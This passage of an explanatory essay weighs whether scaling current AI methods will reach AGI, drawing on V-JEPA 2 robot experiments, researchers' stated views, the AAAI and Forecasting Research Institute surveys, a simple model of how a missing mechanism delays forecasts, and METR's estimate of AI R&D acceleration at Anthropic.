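| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For the last two tasks, the robot received pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. These are good results with so little robot data, but the labs differed from training mainly in what the robot saw. The type of arm and the effect of each command were the same.

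Moving the camera was a harder test because the model has to infer from the picture which way a command will move the arm. A change in camera position can therefore have much the same effect as rotating the controls in the four-button game. The model was sensitive to the camera's position, and Assran and colleagues tried different positions by hand until they found one that worked.

Scaling improves the video representation. More videos, a larger model, longer training and higher resolution together raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4.0 points, to 88.2%. Enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters also improved its predictions of what people in kitchen videos would do next, from 32.7 to 38.0 on a 100-point scale. But these tests involve no robot actions. Bateman and colleagues' results from October 2026 suggest that the variety of actions in the data could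 matter more for control than the number of recordings, although their model generated video and was not a JEPA.

Researchers continue to develop robots based on these representations. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), for example, uses them for models that both predict the world and choose actions. But according to Zidan and colleagues, the field's persistent problems include errors that build up over long predictions and the transfer from simulation to real robots.

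They also repeat a common argument for world models, that language models lack a lasting picture of the world and struggle to plan far ahead. This argument is now hard to defend for games and software, but it is more plausible for robots, where a model can't easily write down everything it needs to know about touch and movement. The comparison between V-JEPA 2 and Octo doesn't settle whether a robot needs a separate planner, though, because the two systems also differed in their pretraining. V-JEPA 2 is itself partly a product of scaling, since most of its knowledge comes from prediction on a huge dataset.

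### Addition or product?

A mechanism is an addition to scaling if a designer has to build it in or ask for it, and a product of scaling if a trained system produces it when given only a goal and general tools. A mechanism can move from one category to the other, as world models written in code seem to be doing.

An experimenter could tell the two apart by testing the same frozen model with the mechanism required, with it available but not mentioned, and with it blocked. Comparing the scores would distinguish three cases.

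| Pattern of scores | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Required is best; available and blocked are equal | The mechanism helps, but the model doesn't supply it |
| Required and available are equal; blocked is worst | The mechanism helps, and the model supplies it |
| All three are equal | The model doesn't need the mechanism for this task |

Rodionov's study covers the first two conditions but not the third, since no version of the agent had to play without Python. The full treatment's lead over text notes also showed no steady trend as the models improved. It ranged from 2 to 13 points and sometimes grew with more reasoning effort.

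Deciding the model's actions in advance blocks exploration. *ExplorationBench* (2026) has a suitable design, in which a system investigating a world with hidden rules either chooses its own tests, receives the results of a fixed series of tests, or receives no results. *Theory of Space* (2026) similarly separates exploring a place from reasoning about another agent's record of it. An equivalent experiment for planning would compare a search planner with a network trained to choose actions directly, using the same video encoder and robot data for both.

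Such tests show whether a finished model has an ability, but not which part of training produced it. To find that out, developers would have to train matched models of several sizes, some with rewards for exploring or for testing written rules and some without, and then try them all on kinds of rules that none had practised. If the ability appeared only in the models trained with those rewards, the rewards would be an addition to scaling in the strict sense, even though they added no new part to the finished network.

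## What do researchers expect, and what follows for AI forecasts?

No developer appears to have published matched experiments of this kind on its largest models, so forecasters have to judge for themselves whether current methods lack something. They usually express their judgement as a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they define AGI differently, so two people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. A Chinese essay, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), contrasts four definitions, which are based on economic value (OpenAI), a profile of mental abilities (Google DeepMind), the speeding up of science (Anthropic) and the efficiency of learning (Chollet). Chollet's comes closest to requiring a system to cope with new rules. As ARC Prize words it, an AGI could acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

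### Who thinks the current recipe is enough?

The leaders of the largest AI companies are among the most confident. Amodei had said that AGI could come "as early as 2026", according to Fortune (2025), and in February 2026 he still thought that more training plus in-context learning might be enough for most of what he expects. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether this was an official announcement, Brockman replied, according to Huxiu, that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a concept about the company's mission and spirit.

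Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further and says AGI arrived with the first large language models. He argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that predicting text is special because it requires so much knowledge of the world, and that a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. This is a good argument that language models can attempt many kinds of task, but a weaker argument that they can cope when rules change, because the models of March 2026 had mastered language and still failed almost completely at games without instructions.

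In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that developers should push scaling as far as it will go and that it might even be enough for AGI. But he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps 5 to 20 years away.

Sutton, Javed and LeCun have argued for a third view, that AI needs a different basis. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. He said it would be more compact than people, read far less than they do, and learn better. His objection concerns efficiency, so it still applies even if a model trained on vast amounts of data scores highly.

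The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has campaigned for nearly ten years for world models made of explicit symbols, saw Astra's notes as a vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said the key question was how robust this ability is, and that he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Explicit rules were useful, as he says, but as far as outsiders know, Astra learned to write them in training. People who expect scaling in the loose sense to suffice can therefore also cite the result as support.

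### People who changed their minds

Chollet's change of view is especially significant because he designed his tests to expose what scaling could not do. In 2025, he compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that after Astra's results he said progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated, and that he moved his AGI forecast to an earlier date. He did not conclude that AGI had arrived, and Mike Knoop, his ARC Prize co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

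The programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) had expected current methods to level off because he thought a model trained on mediocre data would be mediocre. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, his blog post of 30 November, he calls that view "dumb" in retrospect, because developers will eventually fix the environments they use for reinforcement learning. He also points out that the brain needs very little data, and takes this as a sign that AI could become much more efficient. Bach uses almost the same comparison as an objection to current systems.

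Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintains that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He considers it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar jobs. But he has changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. Someone can therefore believe that current models lack basic learning abilities and still expect superintelligence soon.

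Nearly all these people have something to gain from being believed. Amodei and Brockman need investors, and Fortune noted that predictions like theirs help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware and energy. Sutskever, LeCun, Sutton and Javed have founded companies whose value depends on new ideas mattering more than size. Academics have an interest too, since few university groups can afford to train the largest models and their work is more useful if the field still has unsolved problems. Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea to pursue a different approach to AI, so Chollet's shorter forecast goes somewhat against his own interest. That makes it more credible than a similar statement from a company that sells large models.

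### What the surveys asked

The best-known survey on scaling appeared in a March 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025). In the survey, 76% of respondents rated "scaling up current approaches" as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, 67% of whom worked in academia and 19% in companies.

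The question covered every current approach, though people often cite the figure as a verdict on language models. It also left respondents to decide what counted as scaling an approach up, so two people could give opposite answers without disagreeing about any fact if one had the strict sense in mind and the other the loose sense. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the panel identified, including long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning and memory of particular events. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believed in early 2025, but it predates all the results of 2026, including the first clear cases of frozen models improving with practice, so it is poor evidence of their current views.

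In a newer survey, run between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) when AGI would come. It did not ask them whether scaling would produce AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions.

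1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave a date, assuming this happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

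News reports tend to drop the assumption. A forecaster who used the experts' numbers would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The milestone is also much more demanding than many others with the same name. A system that wrote software and proved theorems better than anyone would still not meet it if it gave mediocre tax advice. The panel answered four months before Astra's release, so some members might give earlier dates today.

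### From a trend line to a date

Many forecasts begin with a benchmark trend. A common choice is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task, in human expert time, a model can complete with a given success rate. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, built a forecasting model on this measure. Its milestone is an Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasting model uses time horizons to set how much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need, then estimates when a company will have that much.

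The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made its own forecasts of the time horizon. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert did not expect that until 2030. Either many experts expected the trend to slow, or they did not check one answer against the other. The median superforecaster gave 2028, which is closer to the trend.

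Extrapolating such a trend also assumes that skill on the test carries over to work in which the rules may change. Singh and colleagues found some evidence against this. The small model they trained on ordinary command-line tasks improved rapidly on those tasks, but little of the improvement carried over to altered ones. A forecaster who had measured only the ordinary tasks would have missed this.

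Even on fixed tasks, the forecast depends on the success rate required. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Closing this roughly tenfold gap would take more than three doublings of the 80% figure. The 70 minutes is also shorter than the 3 hours and 6 minutes METR measured in May for Anthropic's Mythos at 80%, so the comparison may depend as much on the tests as on the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

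### What a missing mechanism does to the median

If the current approach lacks something, such as reliable structural revision, a forecast based on a trend line would give too early a date, because finding the missing mechanism would take extra time.

At the start of 2027, a forecaster thinks that if nothing is missing, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next eight years. The median is then four years away, at the start of 2031. The forecaster also gives a probability m that a mechanism is missing, in which case there is an extra delay with a median of h years. The delay follows an exponential distribution, so it has a one-in-two chance of lasting longer than h years, a one-in-four chance of lasting longer than 2h, and so on. The probability of AGI within t years is

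P(t) = (1 − m) · B(t) + m · D(t)

where B(t) is the probability of AGI within t years with no delay, and D(t) is the same probability with the delay added. The table gives the number of years until P(t) reaches 50%.

| Probability that a mechanism is missing | Median delay of 2.5 years | Median delay of 5 years | Median delay of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
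| 50% | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 75% | 6.2 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

If a forecaster thinks a missing mechanism is unlikely, the time needed to find it has little effect on their median forecast for when AGI arrives. At a 25% probability that a mechanism is missing, quadrupling the delay moves the median by less than half a year. At 75%, the same change moves it by almost four years. Even at 25%, though, quadrupling the delay raises the chance that AGI has still not arrived after 15 years from 1% to 12%, which would matter to a government planning for both outcomes.

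The 76% in the AAAI survey is the share of respondents who thought success unlikely, not an estimate of m. Some of them may have put the chance of success at 40% and others at 1%. The question also didn't cover how long it would take to find a missing piece. In this example, that time matters a great deal to anyone who is fairly sure a piece is missing.

### Could AI find the missing piece?

If AI made the search twice as fast, the forecaster would move one column to the left. With m at 75%, that could bring the median forward from 10.0 years to 7.5. With m at 25%, it would gain only about two months. (Faster research would presumably also shorten the original eight years, which the table leaves out.)

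The most detailed outside evidence about such a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

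The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress and so exaggerated its later acceleration.

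METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls its 80% estimate very uncertain, and outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

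An acceleration on well-specified tasks may not shorten the search for a missing mechanism by the same factor. A well-specified task comes with a way to tell whether the answer is right, whereas researchers looking for a new way to learn may not know what they are looking for. Thomas Kwa, of METR, made a related point about Anthropic's report that its output of code had grown eightfold. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and half on work that AI doesn't speed up. If coding becomes k times as fast, their overall speed rises by a factor of

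1 / (0.5 + 0.5/k)

With k = 8 this is 1.8, and it can never exceed 2. Kwa stresses that the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree with it.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, holds a similar view about where AI will help. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering the huge computing systems used for training. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". However, if researchers could find a missing mechanism by trying many ideas, easier experiments would help them find it, which partly weakens his argument. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

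Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. The AI Futures Project, which had changed its dates only slightly in its previous update, now expects much faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months, and whether people are reacting too strongly to a few points on one graph.

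That criticism fits the longer record. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, in 2023 and 2024 the forecasters it follows mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. A forecaster who weighed evidence perfectly would not revise in a predictable pattern, so a run of changes in one direction may mean that people are slow to update. It could also mean that they were all reacting to the same surprising news.

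### How earlier predictions turned out

Chollet's prediction about ARC-AGI-3 is a useful case because it was public, recent and conditional. In February 2026 posts quoted in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex, before the test's release, he expected models to saturate it in "about one year". He also wrote that scores would rise quickly if the big labs targeted it directly. Astra saturated the test in September, about six months after its release, which explains his remark about the speed of progress.

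He may have been too hard on himself. His February post described how poorly models did with a minimal harness, whereas Astra's near-perfect score came with OpenAI's own memory settings. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the test in the standard harness, and no model has done so yet. By that standard, his forecast of a year has not yet failed. One participant in the discussion also pointed out that six months is a small error for a forecast of this kind. ARC Prize was more clearly wrong to expect people to stay ahead in efficiency.

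The panel was also too cautious in forecasting the time horizon. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and came within half an hour of the experts'.

Predictions about AI at work have tended to fail in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by early September and marked four as missed: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, AI agents would join the workforce, and AI would be smarter than any human. The fifth, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The site is little known, its sample is a tiny set of the most publicized predictions, and it counts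 a forecast as missed whether the event came a year late or never happened.

Still, we would expect this contrast if skill on tests carries over only slowly to changing work. An olympiad problem has fixed rules and a definite answer, while a radiologist or an office worker deals with new equipment and procedures and with people who change what they want. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet about ten tasks for AI. When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.
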